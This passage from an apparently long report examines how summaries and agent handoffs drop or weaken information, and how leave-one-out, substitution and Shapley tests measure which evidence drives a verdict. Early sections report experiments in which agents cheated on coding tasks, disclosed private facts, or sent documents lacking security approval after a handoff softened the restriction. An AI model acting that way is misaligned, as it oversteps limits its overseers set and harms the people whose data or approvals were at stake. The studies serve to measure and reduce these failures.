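Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the rules, and the tenth about two, even though the summarizing instructions specifically asked for constraints. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so omitted rules didn't return. The two models with the most room for text scored about the same on the programming tests however often they compacted. The tests measured whether the program worked, so nobody could tell from the scores that rules were missing. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

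Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Facts Without Rules*. They wrote 36 scenarios in which an agent hands on information that includes something private, along with a restriction such as leaving it out of the final report. Another model scored how well each item survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact. When the handoff was limited to 25 words, scores for the restrictions fell from 0.88–0.95 to 0.56–0.69 across three models, while scores for the facts needed to do the task stayed at 0.97 or higher.

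The researchers then tested what the next agent did with a private fact. With a clear restriction attached, it disclosed the fact in 2 of 48 cases with one model and 1 of 48 with another. Without the restriction, it disclosed the fact in all 48 cases with the first model and 37 with the second. A vague request to "use discretion" made little difference, with 44 and 38 disclosures. A summary can therefore mention a restriction too vaguely to affect what the next agent does.

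*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of weakening in 1,296 trials on invented office tasks. In each trial, one agent correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A second agent wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action based on it. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the third agent tried to send the document.

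When the handoff passed on the obstacle unchanged, the third agent never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval to someone later in the chain, the requirement weakened or disappeared in 76.7% of trials, and the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened or removed the requirement more often, in 97.2% of trials, but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work, because the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken the requirement and told the third agent that a caveat alone shouldn't stop it.

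Sun and colleagues then tried two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. With no remedy, the agent reading them took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization, without changing the handoffs, reduced it to 1.6%. The two remedies would score about equally on a test of the final action alone, but the second would leave the next reader with the same damaged handoffs. Similarly, a low flip rate can occur because a careful reader compensates for a poor summary.

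### What doctors do with summaries

The readers in all of these experiments were models. Studies with doctors give some idea of how summaries affect people, but many examine only what the summaries leave out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays and agreed on at least one clinically important omission in 24 of the summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used model-written summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive, but the inaccuracies physicians reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. Neither result shows how often an omission would have changed a patient's treatment.

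*The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 93 physicians in Norway to one of three versions of a digital record: clinical notes from a single source, notes from several sources, or notes from several sources with summaries and visual displays added (DigiTeam). The physicians wrote a case summary and a care plan for each of three complex cases from real patients, and the researchers scored these against criteria drawn up by experts.

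Having notes from more sources raised the average score by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 3.3). DigiTeam raised it by a further 6.5 points (3.2 to 9.8), and the physicians took no longer. The trial has not yet passed peer review, and it can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the displays. *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* reports that DigiTeam's developers wrote its summaries by hand during an earlier study, so the result may not carry over to summaries written by a model.

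The result of this trial suggests that people with access to all the evidence don't always make the best use of it. It doesn't show that a summary can safely replace the source, because the physicians could still read the notes, whereas the reader at the root of a pipeline has only the summary.

### When a flip is an improvement

The flip rate uses the reader's decision after reading the source as the standard, which is a problem when the reader misses something important in the source. Suppose the liver injuries appear deep in a long drug file and the regulator overlooks them. The regulator approves the drug after reading the file, but rejects it after reading a summary that mentions the injuries. The test would count this as a flip, although rejecting the drug avoids an expected loss of about 196. If the summary left the injuries out, the regulator would approve the drug both times, and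 the test would count no flip.

Comparing verdicts with later events avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues used a commercial product that forecasts share prices and measured how closely its forecasts matched the companies' actual returns in the next quarter. Compared with forecasts from the full disclosures, those from ordinary summaries matched less closely and those from audited summaries matched 8.3% more closely. Some departures from the source verdict may therefore have been improvements. This is weak evidence, because the paper reports only these relative changes, without the underlying correlations or a margin of error.

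Often nobody will learn the right answer in time, and some decisions prevent anyone from finding out. A regulator who rejects a drug, for example, won't see how it would have affected the patients who never took it. In such cases, if the summary changes the decision, that is a reason to go back to the source and find out why. Similarly, the commercial product keeps the original disclosure when the audit can't resolve a change of verdict.

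That safeguard requires a reader that can process the whole source, as the two models could with a filing or a transcript. When a source is too long for that, researchers have to test how smaller parts of the evidence affect the verdict.

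## Testing whether one item would change the verdict

In a leave-one-out test on the drug file, one item is removed and the reader judges the file again. The item could be a patient's case record, a table of laboratory results or a single sentence. If the verdict reliably changes, a summary that omits the item is likely to mislead this reader. If the verdict stays the same, the item may be irrelevant, the rest of the file may repeat it, or the reader may have already known it.

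To allow for the rereading floor, the test needs repeated readings:

1. Fix the reader, the question and the instructions.
2. Have the reader judge the full evidence several times, and measure the floor by counting how often two of these readings give different verdicts.
3. Remove the item, change nothing else, and have the reader judge the same number of times.
4. Count how often a reading with the item and a reading without it give different verdicts, and compare this with the floor.
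5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with an irrelevant passage of the same length, in case any cut would have the same effect.

Suppose a reader rejects the drug in 19 of 20 readings of a file that mentions liver injuries. If we pick two of those readings at random, their verdicts differ 10% of the time. If the reader rejects the drug in only 3 of 20 readings without the injuries, the verdicts with and without them differ 81.5% of the time, so the injuries clearly matter. If the reader still rejects the drug in 17 of 20, the verdicts differ 18.5% of the time. That is more than 10%, but with so few readings the gap could easily be due to chance.

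The last step matters because cuts can have effects of their own. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) covered parts of long documents with grey boxes and checked whether models could still answer questions about them. Covering random lines changed 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers, depending on the model.

### Removing, adding and replacing

Removing an item shows whether the verdict depends on it, given everything else in the file. If liver injuries are the only signal, removing them lowers the estimated chance of harm from 29.6% to 5%, and the verdict changes from reject to approve.

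Adding a missing item to a summary shows whether the item is enough to change the verdict, given what the summary already contains. Lee and colleagues ran this test with batches of facts from company filings. It is often the only practical test when the source is too long for any reader, because the reader has to read only the summary and the added item.

An item can be enough for a verdict without being needed for it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured both properties for the passages that several methods ranked as most important to a model's answers. With one method and Llama 3 8B, the top two passages alone produced 59% of the accuracy gain that the full text produced. Removing those two passages from the full text reduced that gain by only 19%, so the other passages could largely replace them.

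Replacing an item with its opposite shows whether the reader responds to the item's content. If the file records that doctors looked for liver injuries and found none, the chance of harm is about 1.2%, compared with 5% if the file doesn't mention the liver. Removing the item can hide this difference, because a regulator may take silence about the liver as good news.

A test that replaces an item with a false version must also change anything else that reveals the original. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact, usually a date, in the passages they gave to a model and asked the same question again. If the model answered with the false date, it had relied on the passages, and if it answered with the true date, it had apparently relied on memory. An early version of the test changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics"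 could give the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the number of answers that seemed to come from memory. A test with a false liver report could fail in the same way if laboratory tables elsewhere in the file still showed the damage.

### Probabilities, flips and cost

Testing for a flip shows only whether an item moved the reader's estimate across the threshold. A finding that raises the chance of harm from 5% to 9% doesn't flip the verdict, and neither does one that raises it from 5% to 5.1%. But at 9%, one more small finding would be enough for the reader to reject the drug. Asking the reader to estimate the chance of harm shows the difference between the two findings.

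Asking a reader to estimate the chance of harm also takes fewer readings than asking for a verdict, because each estimate gives more information. If a reader rejects the drug 95% of the time with an item and 85% of the time without it, a tester who records only verdicts needs roughly 140 readings of each version for a good chance of detecting the effect.

Some models also provide the probability of a particular answer, so a tester can measure a small effect without sampling many answers. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), commercial services typically don't expose these probabilities. The probability of an answer also differs from an estimate of harm. A model could be 99% likely to answer "reject" whether its estimate of the chance of harm is 30% or 77%.

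Changes in percentage points can understate the strength of evidence when the probability is close to 0 or 100%. Each strong signal in the drug case multiplies the odds of harm by eight. A first signal raises the chance of harm from 5% to 29.6%, a second independent one raises it to 77.1%, and a third raises it to 96.4%. The third adds only 19 percentage points, compared with 47 for the second, though it is equally strong evidence. Each signal adds the same amount, about 2.08, to the natural logarithm of the odds.

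The amount of reading needed to test every item grows quickly. A file with 500 items, read 20 times in full and 20 times without each item, needs 10,020 readings. If the file has 200,000 tokens, that is about 2 billion tokens to process. Testing each item by adding it to a summary instead, with about 1,000 tokens per reading, would take about 10 million tokens, but the result would then depend on what else the summary contains.

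### Cheaper estimates

Instead of removing each item separately, a tester can remove many at once and work out which ones mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by creating random versions of a text, each missing about half of its sentences, and measuring how likely the model would be to give its original response to each version. It then fits a formula that predicts the logarithm of this likelihood by adding up the weights of the sentences present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

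The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions of a 98-sentence text were enough, about a third of the readings a leave-one-out test would need.

Later methods reduce the computation in other ways. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's *AttriBoT* (2024) tests larger blocks of text before the sentences inside them, and can use a smaller model in place of the real reader, but the smaller the substitute, the less its results match the real reader's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effect of removing text from the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that control how much each word draws on the others. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces how earlier messages in a conversation lead to later ones, scoring by attention took one run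 of the model, compared with 64 for ContextCite. Neither was always more accurate. On one benchmark, ContextCite identified the links between messages better with two of the four models.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates every leave-one-out result with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The method treats removal as gradual, so a token can be partly present. Derivatives give the effect of slightly reducing each token's presence, and random combinations of partial removals show how those effects change as tokens are reduced further. The method then directly tests the few tokens whose estimates are likely to be least accurate.

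Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The guarantee depends on the model being stable, which roughly means that its output changes smoothly as text fades out. The researchers' results on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this. Their method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary reading. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out results would have the weaknesses of the leave-one-out test.

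### When either of two signals is enough

The test's most serious weakness is in handling *redundant evidence*, where any one of several items is enough for the verdict. Suppose a drug file contains the liver injuries from the earlier example and an equally strong signal, irregular heartbeats. The two signals are independent given whether the drug is harmful.

| | Only liver injuries in the file | Liver injuries and irregular heartbeats |
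|---|---|---|
| Full file | 29.6%, reject | 77.1%, reject |
| Liver injuries removed | 5%, approve | 29.6%, reject |
| Liver injuries replaced by a clear result | 1.2%, approve | 8.6%, approve |
| Both signals removed | – | 5%, approve |

In the file with two signals, removing either one leaves the verdict at reject, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. A summarizer that dropped every item with a score of zero would drop both, and the regulator would approve a drug with a 77.1% chance of being harmful. Approval has an expected value of −671, compared with 0 for rejection.

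The other tests do better here. Adding either signal to a summary that lacks both changes the verdict to reject. Replacing the report of liver injuries with a finding of no liver injury also changes the verdict, because that finding counts as evidence of safety and offsets most of the effect of the heart problems.

A tester can also see a warning in the chance of harm, which falls from 77.1% to 29.6% when either signal is removed. That would be a strange result for an irrelevant item. On the logarithmic scale, the full file is 3.41 above the threshold for rejection and each signal contributes 2.08, so a tester could predict that removing one signal won't change the verdict but removing both will.

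This prediction fails when the two items repeat the same fact. If a trial report and its abstract describe the same liver injuries, removing one description changes neither the verdict nor the chance of harm. In about a fifth of the questions that Yuan and colleagues sampled from a benchmark of long documents, the fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage that the benchmark listed as evidence. In a pooled sample, this was true of 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. A language model did the original annotation, and two people who checked a subset found that it had missed some copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

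The researchers then tested four models on facts that appeared more than once. When they covered only the listed passage, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the answers, someone testing a single passage would have concluded that it didn't matter, although the answer depended on the fact it contained. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, but the effect was large in all four.

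Random removal, as in ContextCite, handles copies better than leave-one-out because it sometimes removes all of them together. But it gives each copy only part of the credit. Suppose a finding appears twice in the file, either copy is enough for rejection, and each copy is independently removed half the time. The regulator always rejects the drug when a particular copy is present and rejects it half the time when that copy is missing, so the copy scores 0.5. With five copies, each scores only 1/16 and could rank below an item that matters much less. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a passage with copies elsewhere got about a third of the ContextCite score of a passage without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

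A better test removes every copy of a fact at once. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might repeat it, and check each one before covering it. For three models, this had 78% of the effect of covering all the copies found by annotation. Covering every passage that contained the same numbers or key phrases removed at least as many answers, but covered three times as much of the document, much of it unrelated.

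These tests can't show which copy the model read. That matters for checking a citation, but a summary needs only one copy of each fact. A summarizer can therefore remove an item that scores zero and test the rest again. In the file with two signals, removing the heart problems makes the liver injuries decisive, so the summarizer keeps them. The result depends on the order of removal, and every round requires new readings.

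### The "but for" test of causation

Lawyers and philosophers met the same problem long before language models. Under the "but for" test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest fire in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If either alone was enough to burn down the forest, it would have burned without the other, so under the test neither caused the fire. Philosophers call cases like this, with more than one sufficient cause, overdetermination.

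In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair that applies the "but for" test under hypothetical changes to the situation. If the lightning hadn't struck, the forest would have burned only because of the match, so the match was a cause, and the same reasoning makes the lightning a cause. The repair also limits which hypothetical changes count. For the drug, the equivalent test is to remove the heart problems first and then the liver injuries, whose removal now changes the verdict.

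It is hard to choose which hypothetical changes to allow. In Halpern's example, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The antidote would have saved the person if there had been poison, so the 2001 definition counts it as a cause of survival. By similar reasoning, nearly anything in a drug file could matter if the rest of the file were different enough, so the summary would have to include nearly everything.

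Halpern's 2015 definition of causation allows other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. If either the match or the lightning would have started the fire alone, the two together are a cause, and each is only part of it. If the fire required both, each is a cause separately. Similarly, a summary can omit one of two signals if either is enough for rejection, but must keep both if rejection requires both. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to remove items in groups as well as one at a time.

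### Verdicts that rest on prior knowledge

Removing an item can also leave the verdict unchanged because the reader already knew the information in it. Suppose the drug in the file is a well-known one that regulators withdrew after it damaged patients' livers. A model may have learned this in training and reject the drug even if the file no longer mentions liver injuries. It would probably also reject the drug if a new formulation had solved the problem.

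In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how often models keep their verdicts after the evidence they cited is removed. They gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. The models also had to cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers removed the cited sentences, asked again, and repeated this four times. A model that relied only on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences were gone.

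The table shows how much of its initial accuracy each model kept on FEVER, a large set of claims about facts from Wikipedia. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the label that was correct for the full evidence.

| Model | After removing cited evidence once | After removing it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |

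Deng and colleagues attribute these surviving verdicts largely to knowledge from training. That is plausible for FEVER, which includes familiar claims, such as that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. But removing the cited sentences once may leave others that support the same verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence. The steep fall over later rounds suggests that this leftover evidence partly explains the rates in the first column. The 22% and 32% in the second column are stronger evidence of reliance on memory. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

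The researchers also measured the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on three of four datasets, it moved towards the model's state when judging claims from memory. This is weaker support because the from-memory prompts contained no evidence, so removing sentences from almost any prompt would make it more like them.

Training can make a model much more sensitive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on claims with their evidence and on the same claims without it, where the correct response was "not enough information". After one removal of evidence, the model kept only about 1% of its initial accuracy on FEVER. A version trained only on claims with their evidence started with about the same accuracy but kept 89% of it. However, the first model's training closely resembled the test, so the result doesn't show that, on other tasks, the model would ignore what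 it remembers.

Prior knowledge also makes comparisons between items unreliable. Trinh and colleagues ranked passages by their importance to a model's answers, before and after training the model on related documents. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. A passage can therefore drop in the ranking because the model has learned its contents, even though it supports the answer as well as before.

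An item has no value of information for a reader that already knows it. But the summary may go to other readers, and what a model remembers may be out of date. A tester can check for prior knowledge by asking the question with no evidence, or by giving the drug an invented name.

However, a model that can answer from memory may still rely on the passages it is given. Abbas and colleagues found 220 cases in which a model with about 7 billion parameters could state the right value without any passages. When the passages gave a false value, the model followed them in 191 of those cases. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory.

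The substitution test showed this more clearly than removal did. Leave-one-out scores from the same models reached only 0.54 to 0.67 at identifying which answers came from memory, where 0.5 is chance. After a passage is removed, the model can repeat the same answer from memory or from another passage, and a tester can't tell which, whereas a false value gives the model two different answers to choose between.

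The result still depends on how far the false value is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers came from memory, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected to the source. For a drug file, a believable change, such as from "twelve patients had liver injuries" to "two patients had liver injuries", would therefore be a better test than an absurd one.

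### Conclusions that a few data points can reverse

Statisticians use similar tests to see how much a study's conclusion depends on a small part of its data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) looked for the few observations whose removal would change an economic result the most. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. In an Oregon study of the US health insurance programme Medicaid, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the estimated effect on some health outcomes. Other results they examined still held with 5% or even 10% of the data removed.

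Testing every possible removal would be impractical. A dataset of 400 observations has over a billion groups of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how the estimate would change if each observation counted slightly less. They add up the largest effects until the total is big enough to reverse the conclusion, then repeat the analysis without those observations. The conclusion is certain to be fragile if it reverses, but some other small group might still reverse it if this one doesn't.

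This shortcut works because removing a few observations usually changes a statistical estimate by about the sum of their separate effects. It scores each observation by how much removing it changes the estimate. Scoring each one by whether removing it reverses the conclusion would fail, because every observation could score zero even when removing several together would reverse it. Adding up changes in a reader's estimate of harm might work for independent signals, but not for repeated facts. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same approach to studies of gene activity, where the observations are cells.

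Medical researchers use a simpler measure, the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to be different for a trial to lose statistical significance. In *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024) trace the index to a 2014 proposal by Walsh and colleagues. Researchers calculate it by changing outcomes, so it is a kind of substitution test. Suppose 9 of 100 patients on a placebo have a heart attack, compared with 1 of 100 on a drug. The difference is significant, with a p-value of 0.018. If one more patient on the drug had a heart attack, the p-value would be 0.058, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the fragility index is 1.

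Many published results are nearly as fragile. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) found a median fragility index of 4 in 47 trials with 138,235 participants in total. An analysis of 166 trials in anaesthesia and critical care, reported in the *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019), found a median of 3. *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials* (Matics, Khan and colleagues, 2017) found a median of 7 in 17 trials in children.

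A treatment can work despite a low index. In the heart attack example, the drug still looks beneficial after the extra case, and the p-value has only crossed a conventional threshold. Broderick and colleagues similarly advise against discarding a fragile result, but suggest more caution in applying it to people who differ from those in the study.

Likewise, if the verdict on a drug depends on a single case record, a regulator should have somebody check the original before rejecting the drug.

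## Evidence that is decisive only in combination

Suppose one chunk of the drug file reports the weak signal from earlier, a slight excess of headaches, and another reports an equally weak signal, a slight excess of dizziness. The two signals are independent given whether the drug is harmful. Either signal alone puts the chance of harm at 7.3%, which is too low to reject the drug. Together they raise it to 10.6%, and the regulator should reject the drug. Evidence is *jointly decisive* when the items change the verdict together but none does so alone.

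Of every 1,000 drugs, 4.5 are harmful and show both signals, and 38 are safe and show both. Approving the drugs that show both would change the regulator's expected value by 0.038 × 100 − 0.0045 × 900 = −0.25. Seeing both signals lets the regulator reject these drugs, so the pair is worth 0.25, although each signal alone is worth 0.

That is far smaller than the 26.5 for the strong signal, but weak signals can accumulate. If ten chunks each contain a different weak signal, the chance of harm is 75% and approving the drug has an expected value of −652. Each of the ten leaves has only its own chunk, which implies a 7.3% chance of harm, so each could reasonably write "no significant safety concern" and would vote to approve the drug.

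Redundant evidence has the opposite pattern, as a comparison with the two strong signals from the previous section shows.

| | Two strong signals | Two weak signals |
|---|---|---|
| File with both signals | 77.1%, reject | 10.6%, reject |
| Removing one from that file | 29.6%, verdict unchanged | 7.3%, verdict changes |
| Adding one to a file with neither | 29.6%, verdict changes | 7.3%, verdict unchanged |

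A leave-one-out test, which removes each item from the whole file in turn to see whether the decision changes, detects two items that are decisive only together. It misses two items that are each decisive alone, because removing either one leaves the other to support the same decision. Testing what a single item adds on its own detects the second kind of pair but misses the first. A summarizer that reads only one chunk of the file is more or less limited to this second test, because it can judge only what its chunk would add to a file it hasn't seen.

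Both tests fail when a file contains three weak signals. The full file gives a 15.1% chance of harm. Removing one signal lowers the chance to 10.6%, and adding one to a file with none raises it to 7.3%. Neither change alters the verdict, so every signal scores zero on both tests. But a summary that drops any two of the signals does change the verdict.

American prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence that is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome of the trial. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction and held that courts must judge withheld items together, not one at a time. It also made prosecutors responsible for finding out what favourable evidence the police held. Without that duty, each official could have truthfully said that the evidence they knew about would not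 have changed the outcome.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, apply these terms to information. Under their definition, two signals are complements only if each becomes more valuable in every decision problem when the other is available, and substitutes only if each becomes less valuable in every decision problem.

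The two weak signals don't meet either definition. With a 5% prior chance of harm, one signal is worth nothing alone and 0.25 once the regulator has the other, so they act as complements. With an 8% prior, one signal is enough for rejection and is worth 3.2. The pair is worth 3.6, so the second signal adds only 0.4 and they act as substitutes. Whether the summary needs both the headaches and the dizziness therefore depends on the prior and on what the regulator stands to lose. A leaf can't determine this from the signals alone, even if it has both.

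Some signals are complements whatever the decision. In a blinded trial, one chunk might show that group A had many more liver injuries than group B, and another might contain the key showing which group received the drug. If each group was equally likely to have received it, the first chunk alone doesn't show whether the drug causes injuries or prevents them, and the key contains no information about injuries. Anyone who has to decide on that question can settle it with both chunks but learns nothing useful from either alone. A leaf given only the key would have a short administrative table to summarize, which is the kind of content summarizers drop.

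Börgers and colleagues give an explicit test for the simplest case, with two possible truths and two possible results for each signal. In general, they build two artificial signals from the original pair and check whether one is at least as useful as the other in every decision. Blackwell introduced this kind of comparison.

### Testing items in groups

The direct way to find jointly decisive evidence is to remove or add several items at once, but the number of combinations soon makes this impractical. A file with 500 items has 124,750 pairs, about 20.7 million groups of three, and 2 to the power of 500 possible groups of any size. If the file is 200,000 tokens long and each test takes 20 readings, testing every pair would take about 500 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for testing every item separately.

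A tester can group related items, such as every report of headaches or every record from one hospital. But the tester has to guess which items belong together, and might put reports of headaches and reports of dizziness in different groups.

Another approach scores each item by its average effect across many groups. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. A tester adds the items to an empty file one at a time and notes which one changes the verdict to reject. An item's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which it changes the verdict. With 500 items there are too many orders to check, but a tester can estimate the scores from a random sample of them.

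Each signal scores 1/2 in both pairs, because the verdict always changes when the second signal arrives in the weak pair and when the first arrives in the strong pair. The Shapley value therefore detects both pairs, which neither single-item test does, but it can't show whether a summary may drop one of the two signals. To find out, a tester has to compare the verdicts for the pair, counting rejection as 1 and approval as 0. The tester takes the verdict with both signals, subtracts the verdicts with each one alone, and adds the verdict with neither. The result is 1 for the weak pair, so the summary must keep both signals, and −1 for the strong pair, so it can keep just one.

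Finding one set of items that is enough for the verdict is much easier than finding every such set. Removing items in turn and retesting what remains, as with the redundant signals, takes about 500 tests for 500 items, though the result may not be the smallest set possible. With three weak signals and no other evidence, this method drops one. With the remaining two, the chance of harm is 10.6% instead of 15.1%. That margin is narrower, so a reader who weighed the evidence or the risk slightly differently might approve the drug.

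All of these methods require a reader that can take in the whole file, or at least everything in it that might matter. In a recursive pipeline, the leaves must select what to keep before any such reader is involved.

### What a leaf must distinguish

To guarantee that summarizing never changes the verdict, a leaf must summarize two possible contents of its chunk differently if anything the other chunks could contain would make the verdict differ between them. Otherwise, the two can share a summary.

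The leaf that finds headaches must report them, even though headaches alone don't change the verdict, because the dizziness might be in another chunk. It can leave out the names of the trial's investigators if nothing the other chunks could contain would make them matter. But if another chunk might reveal that one investigator had falsified data, the leaf must keep the names. How much a leaf can drop depends heavily on what the leaf assumes the rest of the file could contain.

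Information theorists know the rule from studying messages sent to someone who already has related information. Simeone, in *Source Coding With Side Information*, credits it to Hans Witsenhausen's 1976 work and illustrates it with the problem of synchronizing two copies of a file. The sender has a three-bit file, and the receiver has a version that differs from it in at most one bit. The sender can use the same label for 000 and 111 because no version is within one bit of both, so the receiver can always tell which is meant. The eight possible files form four such pairs, so the sender needs only four labels, which take two bits instead of three.

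In that example the receiver wants the whole file. Alon Orlitsky and James Roche studied a receiver who wants only the answer to a question that depends on both texts, which is closer to a regulator who wants only a verdict. In 2001 they worked out the shortest average message that gives such a receiver the answer when the sender can encode many files together.

The rule sometimes requires a leaf to report something other than its own chunk's answer to the question. Suppose the question is which number is the second smallest in a long list split into several chunks. If each leaf reports only the second smallest number in its chunk, the root can't work out the answer. For the chunks {3, 8} and {4, 9}, it would receive 8 and 9, but the correct answer is 4. Each leaf has to report its two smallest numbers, and it follows from the rule that no shorter summary is always enough.

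The rule also assumes that the reader has all the other chunks in full, which is never true at the root. If every leaf applies the rule, several can omit the same fact. Suppose a trial report and its abstract always agree about liver injuries but are in different chunks. The leaf with the report can leave the injuries out because anyone with the abstract would know about them, and the leaf with the abstract can leave them out for the same reason. Neither summary passed to the root then mentions the injuries. This can't happen if every combination of chunk contents is possible, but real files contain many passages that repeat or constrain each other. To be safe, a leaf shouldn't omit information on the assumption that another leaf will report it.

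### Evidence that adds up

The rule doesn't require long messages when the evidence is independent. Each weak signal, like each strong one, then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, called its log-likelihood ratio. A weak signal is 1.5 times as common for harmful drugs as for safe ones, so it adds the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41. Raising the chance of harm from 5% to the 10% threshold requires an increase of 0.75. One weak signal is therefore not enough, but two are, since together they add 0.81.

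Each leaf can therefore reduce its chunk to a single number, however long the chunk is, and the root adds these and compares the total with 0.75. A leaf that looks for a weak signal and finds none must report that too, because the absence contributes −0.13. If three of ten chunks contain a weak signal and the other seven don't, the total is 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the regulator should approve the drug.

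A tiny difference between two of these numbers can change the verdict only if the other chunks bring the total close to the threshold, where the two verdicts are almost equally good. An error of 0.1 in the total can change the verdict only when the chance of harm is between about 9.1% and 10.9%, and there the wrong choice loses less than 10. If ten leaves each round to the nearest 0.02, their combined error is at most 0.1. But writing "no significant safety concern" amounts to rounding 0.41 down to zero, and ten such errors add up to 4.1.

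Getting the number is the hard part, because a leaf has to estimate how much more common its findings are for harmful drugs than for safe ones, and a language model may do that badly. The numbers also can't be added if the evidence overlaps. If two chunks describe the same patients' headaches, adding 0.41 twice leads the regulator to reject a drug with only a 7.3% chance of being harmful. To prevent this, each leaf would have to report which patients it counted, which can take much more than one number.

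### Evidence that has to be matched

Suppose the regulator will reject the drug if any patient taking a blood thinner had internal bleeding. One chunk lists the patients who took a blood thinner, and another lists those who had internal bleeding. The decision depends on whether any patient is on both lists.

Any two different lists of patients on blood thinners differ by at least one patient. If that patient is the only one who bled, the two lists lead to different verdicts, so by the distinguishing rule every possible list needs its own summary. A trial with 10,000 patients has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible lists, so in the worst case the leaf has to send 10,000 bits. That would fill 1,250 characters in an ideal code that no person could read. A normal summary, such as "about half of the patients took a blood thinner", would be accurate but wouldn't be enough to determine the verdict.

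Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness. They have proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits the leaves need to send grows in proportion to the number of patients, even if the leaves can send messages back and forth, make random choices and give the wrong answer in a small fixed share of cases. A better language model wouldn't help, because the limit applies to the length of the messages, however skillfully they are written.

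The problem is easier when few patients bled. If only twelve did, their leaf can list them in a line or two, and the root can send their patient numbers to the other leaf, which then only has to answer yes or no. This requires a second exchange, because in a single pass the leaf with the blood thinner entries has no list of the twelve patients. Arranging the file so that the entries to be matched end up in the same chunk also avoids the problem.

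### Where divided reading goes wrong

Real questions fall between adding and matching, and it is often unclear beforehand how much a pipeline will lose by dividing the text. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of error. Task noise is the loss that dividing the text would cause even with the best possible leaf reports and the best possible root. Aggregator noise comes from a root that combines good reports badly. Model noise comes from leaves that misread their chunks, which they tend to do more as the chunks get longer.

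Each source of error reduces the score by some fraction, and the fractions multiply:

pipeline's score ÷ perfect score = task × aggregator × model

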